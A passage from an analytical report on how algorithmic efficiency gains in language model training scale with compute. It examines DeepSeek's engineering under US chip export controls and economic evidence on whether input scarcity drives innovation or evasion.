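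The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one improvement at a time. The test model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The researchers measured how much compute each version needed to reach a *loss* of 5.3, where loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Most improvements were small. A newer activation function, the simple formula applied inside each layer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A better way to represent word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. The schedule for adjusting the parameters made less than a 5 percent difference. The largest gain in this group, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers in a stable range.

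The gains also did not multiply. When the team undid four improvements at once to recreate an early Transformer, the individual results predicted a 3.55× loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33×. They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one piece at a time and dominated language modelling before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7× difference, but the measured difference was 7.9×. The team compares this to a modern car fitted with a Ford Model T engine, which may run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't suit one another. Multiplying the improvements claimed in separate technical papers will therefore give too high a total.

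The 7.9× rises to about 76× when multiplied by published estimates for three improvements that the experiments did not cover: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, 3× for better data, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into pieces. The 22,000× is still about 290 times larger.

To explain it, the team trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, none larger than 29 million parameters, and fitted the same formula to each type of network:

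loss − 1.9 = k × C^(−α).

C is training compute, k is a constant, and 1.9 is an estimate of the lowest loss any model can reach, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α determines how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the early Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. So the improvements of the past several years barely changed how well Transformers scale, while the switch from LSTMs to Transformers improved scaling much more.

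Setting the two curves equal shows that the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The paper takes 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the compute budget of 2023, which is about seven tenfold increases above the compute of the small models. That is enough to raise the gain from 7.9× to several thousand.

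The other scale-dependent gain comes from a change in how developers divide compute between a bigger network and more text. Under the rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, the number of parameters grows with compute (C) as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found, in the study known as Chinchilla after its model, that the two should grow at about the same pace. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the published formulas, without training models to test it. The gain is negligible at around 10²⁰ FLOP and grows with more compute.

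The estimated gains for 2023 are 352× from replacing LSTMs with Transformers under Kaplan's rule, 3.7× from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6× from everything else examined. The total is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The first two gains depend on scale, and they account for 88 percent of the total when it is measured in logarithms, so that multiplied gains add up. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole decade of algorithmic progress might have been worth only 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would have provided over ten years.

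3,360× is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×. The team suggests that data selection, better text splitting, errors in the exponents or many smaller innovations could account for the difference.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments on eight older Nvidia GPUs over three days, and their extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. They tested its sensitivity by making the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25 percent smaller or larger. The total gain for 2023 ranged from 485× to 35,860× when the curves were fixed to match the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930× for the same period. The total is very uncertain, but the two scale-dependent changes account for most of it in every variant they tried.

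The baseline may also be unfair. Researchers have spent years working out the best settings for Transformers, but there is little published work on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. The study includes no experiments on data and covers innovations only up to 2023, before reasoning models.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that Gundlach and colleagues understate scale dependence by counting mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed 2× gain. Forethought cites two later studies, one that puts the gain at 7× for 10²² FLOP and another that puts it at 20× for 10²⁰ FLOP. Although the studies disagree about the size of the gain, both find that it grows with compute.

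Scale dependence also means that a measured rate of progress depends on the baseline algorithm. If a laboratory trains larger and larger mixture-of-experts Transformers and changes nothing else, its algorithms seem to improve by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, they do not improve at all, because the gain stays at 2×. Conventional accounting would count part of the growth in compute as algorithmic progress, even though the algorithm had not changed.

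*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress so far has mostly favoured large scales, and offers a useful extreme case. In the notation used earlier, the usual formula is x = A × C. Replace it with

x = min(A, C) × C,

where min(A, C) is the smaller of the two. A developer with C = 100 and A = 50 has x = 5,000, and doubling A doubles the result. Once A reaches 100, further improvements do nothing and x stays at 10,000 until the developer gets more compute. The paper does not claim that real algorithms behave like this. But the more they do, the less a developer can make up for missing chips with research.

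### What a developer with little compute can gain

Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago asked whether language models could keep improving if access to compute stopped growing. They call an advance *compute-independent* if it helps about equally at every scale, and *compute-dependent* if it helps a lot at large scale but helps little or even does harm at small scale.

The case studies classify the Transformer, mixture-of-experts designs and sparse attention as compute-dependent, with estimated gains of 20–50×, about 7× and 4.8–7× respectively. Sparse attention saves work by relating each word to only some of the others. The compute-independent group includes layer normalization, FlashAttention (a faster way to run the Transformer's central calculation on a GPU) and a better encoding of word order.

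Some of these classifications rest more on argument than on measurement. They count sparse attention as compute-dependent because its benefits show mainly on very long texts, which take a lot of compute to process. They acknowledge that their 11× gain for DeepSeek-V3 over Llama 3.1 405B comes from comparing GPU-hours on different chips.

They then trained small language models at two sizes with nanoGPT, a compact open-source program. The compute-independent advances together gave a gain of up to 3.5×. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and only caught up with the baseline as the models grew. That fits the theory but does not confirm its most important prediction, that these advances give large gains at high compute.

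The two teams agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both find that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, and that the improvements that work at any scale together give a single-digit gain. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 1.7× gain from better encoding of word order, compared with 1.44× in the MIT experiments.

The two groups disagree about what that factor means for a small developer. Sanderson and colleagues stress that it exists, and conclude that hardware controls may slow progress but cannot prevent all of it. Gundlach and colleagues stress that it is small compared with the gains at the frontier, and conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress. Both can be right, because a one-off gain of 3.5× would make up for a compute shortage of about that size, but not for one that keeps growing.

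Forethought roughly estimates the long-run difference using an earlier version of the MIT paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400× for developers that kept scaling up, doubling about every 7 months, and 155× for a developer held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155× came from the one-time switch to Transformers.

FLOP counts also miss some gains that matter to a developer short of chips. FlashAttention performs the same number of operations in less time, so the same GPU does more useful work per hour. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly describes the value of methods that let models handle long texts without running out of memory as important and hard to quantify. Gains like FlashAttention's are limited, however, because a chip cannot be more than 100 percent busy.

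A "small" model in these studies is also far smaller than anything a company under export controls would train. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 300 times the 2023 compute budget in the MIT extrapolation. At that size a developer already gets most of the Transformer's advantage, though a rival with ten times the compute would get more. The 155× figure at 10¹⁸ FLOP is therefore much more relevant to a university laboratory than to DeepSeek.

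### Better data and reinforcement learning

Scale dependence cannot explain all of the improvement. Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year to February 2026 even though training compute grew little. It also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that used about the same training compute and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That comparison implies algorithmic gains of 2–5× a year.

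In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that much of the improvement not explained by compute comes from better training data, and objects to calling it all "algorithmic progress". Early developers trained on largely unfiltered web pages. Later developers filter heavily, pay experts to write material and generate synthetic text for the tasks they care about. Surge AI, which sells training data, had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

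Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*) chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for each model. They could not compare losses because the models were trained on different text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data gave a gain of 12.0× and better recipes gave 3.7×.

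The combined gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× gives 44×, so here too separate gains overstate the total. The yearly rate is also about half the 3× in the 2024 estimate. Patel and Han give several reasons, including that their models may be too small to show scale-dependent gains.

An informal check on real costs is consistent with this. Nanochat, a small open-source project by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a test of reasoning and knowledge and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides this fall of about 600× into 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from faster code. The hardware figure is based on a measured trend, but the other three are guesses chosen to produce the right total.

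Unlike the Transformer's gains, gains from better data may shrink with scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste, while very large models can learn from mediocre text and need as much text as possible. Forethought cites a paper that goes further, claiming that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If that is right, data curation helps developers with limited compute more than those with the most. The collections Patel and Han used are also public. But most of them are selections from the same web archive, which limits how much anyone can gain by choosing more carefully.

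Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, the main ingredient of reasoning models, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the approaches that work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning models as an improvement as big as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Ho and Berg (2025) estimate that the gain is equivalent to roughly 10× more pre-training compute. But reasoning models also use far more compute per answer, so a developer short of chips for both training and answering saves much less than 10×.

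Nobody has measured how this gain changes with scale. Forethought expects it to grow, since a model must solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and several studies have found that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. A clean test would be hard to design because the long stages of training before reinforcement learning also affect the result. Companies publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to estimate a trend.

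## What DeepSeek achieved with restricted chips

DeepSeek publishes more about how it trains its models than the leading American companies do. It also did its best-known work on chips that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy US export rules, so its papers show in fair detail what skilled engineers can do with restricted hardware. But much of the debate in early 2025 focused on the $5.6 million cost of V3.

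### The V3 training run

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which do arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but have slower links to one another. Pre-training used 14.8 trillion *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. At 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, it took 2.664 million chip-hours, or a little under two months. Extending the model to longer documents took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

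Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model that Sanderson and colleagues judge to be no better than V3. That is about 11 times the GPU-hours used to train V3, but several factors besides better algorithms contribute to the difference.

Most of the gap comes from how many parameters each model uses per token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, while V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. That is a ratio of 10.9, which would account for nearly the whole gap if the two companies trained on similar amounts of text. Meta could have built a model like V3, because Google had used the same kind of design for translation in 2020. The gap therefore reflects Meta's choice more than a method that only DeepSeek had.

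The companies also trained on different text, and a count of chip-hours cannot separate better data from better algorithms. Correcting for the difference in chips would instead make the factor slightly larger, because an H100 does at least as much work in an hour as an H800. Finally, DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the reasoning of a model from its R1 series, and neither the 5,000 hours of post-training nor the V3 total includes the compute used to build that model.

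### How the techniques save compute and memory

V3's largest reduction in computation comes from its mixture-of-experts design. Many of its layers contain a large set of small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a router scores how well every expert fits and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds their outputs, weighted by score. Each of these layers also has one shared expert that processes every token. The model can store knowledge in all its parameters but uses only about 5.5 percent of them for each token, which reduces the arithmetic. The chips still need enough memory to hold all 671 billion parameters.

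Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. The usual remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but that makes the model somewhat worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score. After each training step, the adjustment goes down if the expert received too many tokens and up if it received too few. The adjustment affects only where tokens go, and the original scores still determine how much each expert's output counts.

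Multi-head latent attention saves memory, mostly when the model is serving users. *Attention* is the step in which a model relates the current token to earlier ones. For every earlier token, the chip stores a *key*, which the model compares with the current token, and a *value*, the information it retrieves if they match. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and the number of users. DeepSeek uses a matrix to compress each token's internal representation into a much shorter list of numbers, and stores that list along with a small key for the token's position. The model recovers the full keys and values when it needs them by multiplying the list by two other matrices. This adds some arithmetic, but a chip serving users usually spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating.

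DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory each number takes and in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range. Engineers normally scale a whole table of numbers to make the largest one fit, so one extreme value can shrink the others until they round to almost zero. DeepSeek gave a separate scale to every 128 intermediate results and to every 128-by-128 block of parameters, so an extreme value affects only its own group. It kept sensitive steps, including attention, in higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit training.

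The H800 caused another problem because it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up many 8-bit products. DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices in a test and found errors of nearly 2 percent. It solved this by moving the partial total to the chip's 32-bit units after every 128 products.

The slow links required the most engineering work. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so tokens constantly travelled between machines. Otherwise the chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing, so DeepSeek developed a scheduling method called DualPipe. It handles two batches at once, so a chip can compute on one while it sends and receives data for the other.

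DeepSeek also designed its token routing around the slower links between servers, which carried 50 gigabytes per second, compared with 160 for the links inside a server. It limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slower link once for each of those servers, then travels over the faster links to the right GPUs. To manage this traffic, engineers reserved 20 of the processing units on every GPU and wrote code in PTX, a language close to Nvidia's machine code.

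The table separates gains that any developer can use from fixes for the chips DeepSeek had.

| Technique | What it saves | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic per token | Any developer, and large training runs most |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory, mainly in serving | Any developer |
| 8-bit training with small scaling groups | Arithmetic time and memory | Any developer whose chips support 8-bit arithmetic |
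| DualPipe | Time spent waiting for data | Any developer, and those with slow links most |
| Four-server limit and reserved processing units | Traffic between servers | Mainly developers with slow links |
| Moving running totals to 32-bit units | Accuracy | Developers whose chips keep short totals |

The techniques in the last two rows bring an H800 closer to what a better chip does on its own. They reduce DeepSeek's chip-hours, which looks like efficiency, but a company with faster links has less use for them. They also become less useful with each new generation of hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, support scaling in small groups directly.

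These workarounds seem to have recovered most of what the H800 lacked. Heim and Huang judged in the ChinaTalk newsletter in January 2025 that the H800 performed similarly to the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's engineers calculated how much link speed a mixture-of-experts model needs. Suppose h numbers represent a token and each expert has an internal width of d. The expert processes the token with three matrix multiplications of 2hd operations each, or 6hd in total. Sending the token to the expert takes h bytes and returning the result, at higher precision, takes 2h, or 3h in total. The ratio is 2d operations per byte, which is 6,144 for the largest V4 model. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second therefore needs links of about 160 gigabytes per second. At that speed the chip can communicate while it calculates, without waiting for data,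 and faster links add little.

Good engineering can therefore largely overcome a restriction on link speed. Restrictions on arithmetic or memory are much harder to get around, because scheduling cannot make a chip calculate faster than its peak rate.

### R1 and the comparison with OpenAI's o1

DeepSeek released R1, its reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. It built R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, finds R1 broadly level with OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests published at the time of release. In a later *Nature* article, DeepSeek put the compute cost of the reinforcement-learning stage at about $294,000. Including the V3 run brings the total to about $5.9 million. Taboga cautions that DeepSeek reported most of these costs itself and that later analyses questioned them.

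Epoch AI estimated that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculated that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. A rough calculation supports the R1 estimate. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3's pre-training alone. Outsiders cannot check the o1 figure this way because OpenAI has not published the model's size or the amount of training text.

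Even if both estimates are right, the tenfold gap does not mean DeepSeek's algorithms were ten times better. OpenAI had shown a preview of o1 four months earlier, so DeepSeek knew the approach worked. It may also have had more direct help. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* reports that American officials and companies have accused DeepSeek of improperly using American know-how, and that DeepSeek has said it did not intentionally train on synthetic data from OpenAI. If OpenAI's outputs were in the training data, part of the gap is compute that OpenAI had already used.

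DeepSeek's prices attracted as much attention as its training costs. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. The gap probably reflects lower serving costs to some extent, but it also includes OpenAI's profit margin, so it is poor evidence about compute.

### What the headline cost leaves out

DeepSeek stated in the V3 paper that the $5.6 million figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and it never claimed that this was the cost of developing V3. The $2 rental price is hypothetical, since DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster and had to obtain the chips before the two-month training run.

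Dollar comparisons with other companies are even less reliable, because each estimate uses its own accounting. Taboga cites the Stanford AI Index, which puts the compute cost of Llama 3.1 405B at $170 million, about 30 times the V3 figure. But at DeepSeek's price of $2 per chip-hour, Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours would have cost $62 million, so much of the apparent thirtyfold advantage comes from different pricing.

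The largest uncertainty is how many chips DeepSeek had in total. Heim and Huang write that it operated Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s and "reportedly" had 50,000 H800s, besides whatever it rented from cloud providers. The 50,000 figure is secondhand, and the V3 paper describes only the 2,048 chips used for training.

If DeepSeek had 50,000 H800s, the V3 run used about 4 percent of them and took as much compute as the whole fleet could supply in 56 hours, leaving the rest for experiments, synthetic data and serving users. If it had only a few thousand H800s, V3 used a large part of the company's best hardware. The widely cited figure for V3 is consistent with either fleet size, so it doesn't establish that a developer with 2,000 chips could have repeated the whole project. Heim and Huang think such a developer probably could not have, because DeepSeek would have needed its larger fleet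 to develop the efficient methods by trial and error.

They also point out that AI companies typically spend 60 to 80 percent of their compute on deployment. A chip shortage may therefore limit how many people a company can serve and how much synthetic data it can generate, even when the training run goes well.

### Whether V3 was ahead of the cost trend

The size of V3's efficiency gain depends on the model it is compared with. Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, five months before V3. An 11-fold gain in five months is a rate of more than 300× a year, far above the 3× to 10× in most estimates of algorithmic progress. But a trend based on two models is unreliable, and Llama's design required an unusually large amount of compute.

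Comparing V3 with GPT-4 gives a very different result. The Stanford AI Index estimates that GPT-4's training compute cost $79 million, a figure Taboga also cites. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so V3 cost about 14 times less 21 months later, a decline of about 4.5× a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that decline. But V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, which was better than the original GPT-4, so the improvement was larger than the drop in cost alone suggests.

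Heim and Huang conclude that V3's reported cost was not unprecedented given past trends, and the history of its methods fits this view. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixture-of-experts language models from Google's GShard in 2020 through Mixtral in January 2024 and many papers later that year, and finds that V3's architecture was not an "out-of-the-blue breakthrough". V3 was probably close to the trend. Its release was surprising mainly because a Chinese company had kept up with the trend using chips that were supposed to hold it back, and had then published the details.

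### V4 and V4.1

DeepSeek released a preview of its next generation, V4, on 24 April 2026, in a large version called Pro and a small one called Flash. V4.1-Flash followed in September. The table's compute figures are rough estimates based on the same rule of six operations per active parameter per token, so they cover only pre-training.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Pre-training compute |
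|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Flash (April 2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 552 billion, plus a 196-billion lookup memory | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

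DeepSeek's largest pre-training run grew about threefold in sixteen months. V4 improved most at handling long texts. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much arithmetic per token and 10 percent as much KV cache as V3.2.

*DeepSeek-V4* estimates that the model trails the frontier by about three to six months, based on reasoning tests in which V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A lag in months does not measure how much compute would be needed to close it, and V4 was still behind on the more difficult agent tasks, in which a model carries out many steps with software tools.

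V4.1-Flash is designed to reduce the cost of running such agents, which read far more text than they write because each new step adds to a long record that the model must reread. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer network split into two halves. The upper half's long-range attention uses keys and values calculated from the lower half's output, so most of the input passes through only 20 layers. As a result, the model activates 8 billion parameters per token when it reads and 16 billion when it writes.

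The company also shrank the KV cache by sharing it between layers and storing it in 4-bit numbers. The part that must stay in high-bandwidth memory takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needed. A million tokens therefore take less than one gigabyte instead of about three and a half.

Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, so this work relieves a shortage that the controls made worse. The saving could also help American companies, which serve agents on chips with limited memory too. DeepSeek has published the design and the model's parameters, so those companies can adopt whatever they find useful.

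V4.1-Flash also seems to need less training compute. DeepSeek reports that before post-training it matches V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding. By the estimates in the table, it did so about five months later with less than half the pre-training compute. DeepSeek attributes part of the improvement to better training data. The model's final stage of post-training used more than 40 "teacher" models, and a count of the final run's compute would leave out the compute used to train them.

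In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1-Flash roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on one benchmark and scored well below it on two others. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, it scored 74.2 to Opus 5's 74.0. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, it scored 36.8 to Opus 5's 56.3. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes scientific tasks that require expert knowledge, it scored 31.2 to Opus 5's 51.8. TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* notes that TNW had not independently verified these figures.

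DeepSeek says the remaining gap is with "giant models" on work that requires expert knowledge. That fits its V4 results, in which the smaller version did worse on knowledge tests because it had fewer parameters, but came close to the larger one on reasoning when it could write longer chains of steps. Efficient design and good post-training have helped a lot in coding, but less on tasks that require a great deal of specialist knowledge, where larger models and longer training runs help most.

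### Chips, money and the move to Huawei

"Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips," DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that Heim and Huang quote. He had an interest in saying so, since an embargo is a more flattering explanation for being behind than poor research. But DeepSeek's later conduct is consistent with his claim, and he would have had little reason to complain about the embargo if he thought efficiency could replace chips.

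In the same remarks, Liang estimated that DeepSeek needed about four times as much compute for the same results, with a factor of two from its training methods and another two from how well it used data. Heim and Huang treat this as a compute disadvantage, but Liang's wording describes less efficient methods. Some months before V3, he thought DeepSeek was behind in efficiency, though it later became the main example of scarcity producing efficiency. V3 may have closed much of that gap, but he still named chips as the main constraint.

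The company's conduct in 2026 points the same way, though less clearly. When it launched V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) told customers that it charges half price outside peak hours to balance demand, which suggests its capacity is tight at busy times. It also announced that requests for V4-Pro would go to the smaller V4.1-Flash until a new Pro model was ready, saying the smaller model was better, faster and cheaper. That may be the whole explanation, but the change also frees chips.

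Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". They describe an exchange in which Huawei supplies hardware, and DeepSeek supplies demanding models and the engineers who make the hardware useful.

It is unclear how far Huawei's chips have replaced Nvidia's in training. Huawei said its chips did some of V4's training, according to The Straits Times. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether export bans covered them. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Huawei chips have since been able to refine V4, but that Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training, which is far more complex than serving. V4 is therefore weak evidence that a developer can train a near-frontier model without governed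 chips.

The evidence for serving is much stronger. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek had designed V4's architecture partly for Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek combined the communication and calculation of V4's experts into a single program, tested it on Nvidia and Huawei hardware, and measured speeds 1.5 to 1.73 times those of a well-tuned conventional version. On 30 September 2026 the company released Ascend versions of six of its software libraries. In December it published the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

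Much of this work consists of rewriting software that already ran well on Nvidia's chips. Like the workarounds for the H800, it is of little use to a company that can buy Nvidia hardware. It helps DeepSeek by making Huawei chips, which the controls do not reach, usable. In this case, efficiency research adds to the supply of ungoverned compute and makes each additional Huawei chip more worth buying.

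Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), relayed an unconfirmed report by The Information that DeepSeek was training a model with 2 trillion parameters and planned to reach 8 trillion. According to the report, DeepSeek also planned to rely on domestic chips for future training. DeepSeek calls V4.1-Flash the smallest member of a new family, with an architecture designed for "scaling to larger models".

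## Whether chip shortages lead labs to efficiency research instead of evasion

DeepSeek became more efficient under the controls and kept looking for chips. People who argue that controls are pointless because scarcity makes developers more efficient are assuming both that a chip shortage produces efficiency research that would not otherwise have happened, and that developers do this research instead of evading the controls. But a shortage could easily push a company into both efficiency research and evasion.

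### What economists expect when an input becomes scarce

The economist John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this *induced innovation*. If chips become scarce and engineers do not, research should shift towards methods that need fewer chip-hours, but the total amount of research won't necessarily grow.

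W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a firm wants to reduce its total costs and has no special reason to save on the input that has recently become more expensive. A dollar saved on electricity is worth the same as a dollar saved on wages. His objection applies well to AI, because compute is one of the largest expenses even for companies that can buy all the chips they want.

Daron Acemoglu's theory of *directed technical change*, developed around 2000, adds an effect that opposes the one Hicks described. Scarcity raises the price of whatever the scarce input produces, which rewards methods that save that input. But a method is also worth more the more widely it is used. A technique that gets 10 percent more work out of every chip adds the equivalent of 10,000 chips to a fleet of 100,000, but only 1,000 to a fleet of 10,000. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily other inputs can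 replace the scarce one. Acemoglu applied this to labour in 2010 and found that a shortage of workers encourages innovation if the new technology makes an additional worker less valuable, and discourages it if the technology makes that worker more valuable.

The same result follows for chips from the notation used earlier. A developer with efficiency A and physical compute C gets value V(AC), so a small improvement in A is worth C · V′(AC). Differentiating with respect to C shows how that reward changes with the number of chips:

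V′(x)(1 − R).

The same expression earlier gave the effect of better algorithms on the value of a chip. A developer that loses chips has less to gain from efficiency research if R is below one, and more to gain if R is above one. If controls cut a developer's compute from 100 units to 25, the reward for a small improvement in A halves for V = √x, stays the same for V = log x, and quadruples for V = 1 − 100/x.

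A chip shortage raises the reward for efficiency research only when greater efficiency also reduces demand for chips. The clearest case is a developer with a fixed target for effective compute, which is the number of chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the target is 200 units and its chips fall from 100 to 25, the developer must raise efficiency to 8 instead of 2 or give up the target. A lab competing at the frontier has no fixed target.

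The calculation ignores the developer's budget, which could matter a great deal. A well-funded company that cannot buy chips can hire researchers instead, so it might do more efficiency research even with R below one. DeepSeek was roughly in this position if, as its founder said, it lacked chips and not funding. But according to Hindustan Times, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and must keep releasing new models to raise money. For them, a shortage that delays a model can also shrink the research budget.

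### How firms responded to earlier export controls

The best direct evidence comes from a rule the United States introduced in 2007 to keep goods with both civilian and military uses away from China's armed forces. The government first proposed to restrict 77 product categories, then dropped 18 of them after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, and follows both groups until 2013.

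The controls cut affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States by 89.5 percent relative to the comparison group. Imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers made up only part of the loss. Affected firms then increased their research and development spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent, with private companies responsible for most of the increase. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products more than quadrupled their patent applications in the related technologies, though from a very low base.

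The patent results are more robust than the spending result. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a similar one, the patent effects remained, but the effect on research spending was no longer statistically significant. The supplier result may suffer from selection bias. The tax records that identify suppliers begin in 2014, so the sample may favour companies that won customers after 2007 because they had developed a replacement.

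This is fairly good evidence that a firm cut off from an input will do more research, but weaker evidence about algorithmic efficiency. The restricted products were mostly physical goods such as electrical machinery, and nobody measured whether firms learned to use less of them per unit of output. Affected firms also patented more in unrelated fields, while their sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation made firms much more productive.

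The study also cannot show whether research replaced evasion, because its import figures come from customs records, which contain only what importers declare. A firm that smuggled a restricted component and filed more patents would look the same in the data as one that filed more patents without smuggling.

Another study that often appears in this debate covers companies that lost customers because of export controls, not access to chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) discusses how Chinese firms adapted to semiconductor controls, then cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which the affected firms raised research spending and patent filings. That study is *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* (Schumacher, 2024), published by the Washington think tank CSIS. Its thirty companies are the members of the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, all from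 the United States and allied countries.

Schumacher examined whether losing Chinese sales had hurt companies' research. He used what managers had told investors to identify the companies affected by each round of controls, then compared research spending in the two years before and after. Companies affected by the October 2022 rules increased research spending by 68 percent, against 27 percent for the others. He suggests that the AI boom may explain the difference, since the controls applied to the products that data centres were buying. After the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, which predated the boom, both groups raised spending by about 30 percent. These results concern the effects of losing sales, so they are not evidence about developers who are short of compute.

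### Whether AI labs would have done the research anyway

The evidence on AI developers is mostly testimony and individual cases. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese industry and policymakers concentrate more on efficient models, adoption, and robots and other physical uses. He attributed this partly to limited compute and capital and partly to Beijing's priorities. Limited capital would push a company towards efficiency even if chips were freely available, so the controls cannot fully explain this focus.

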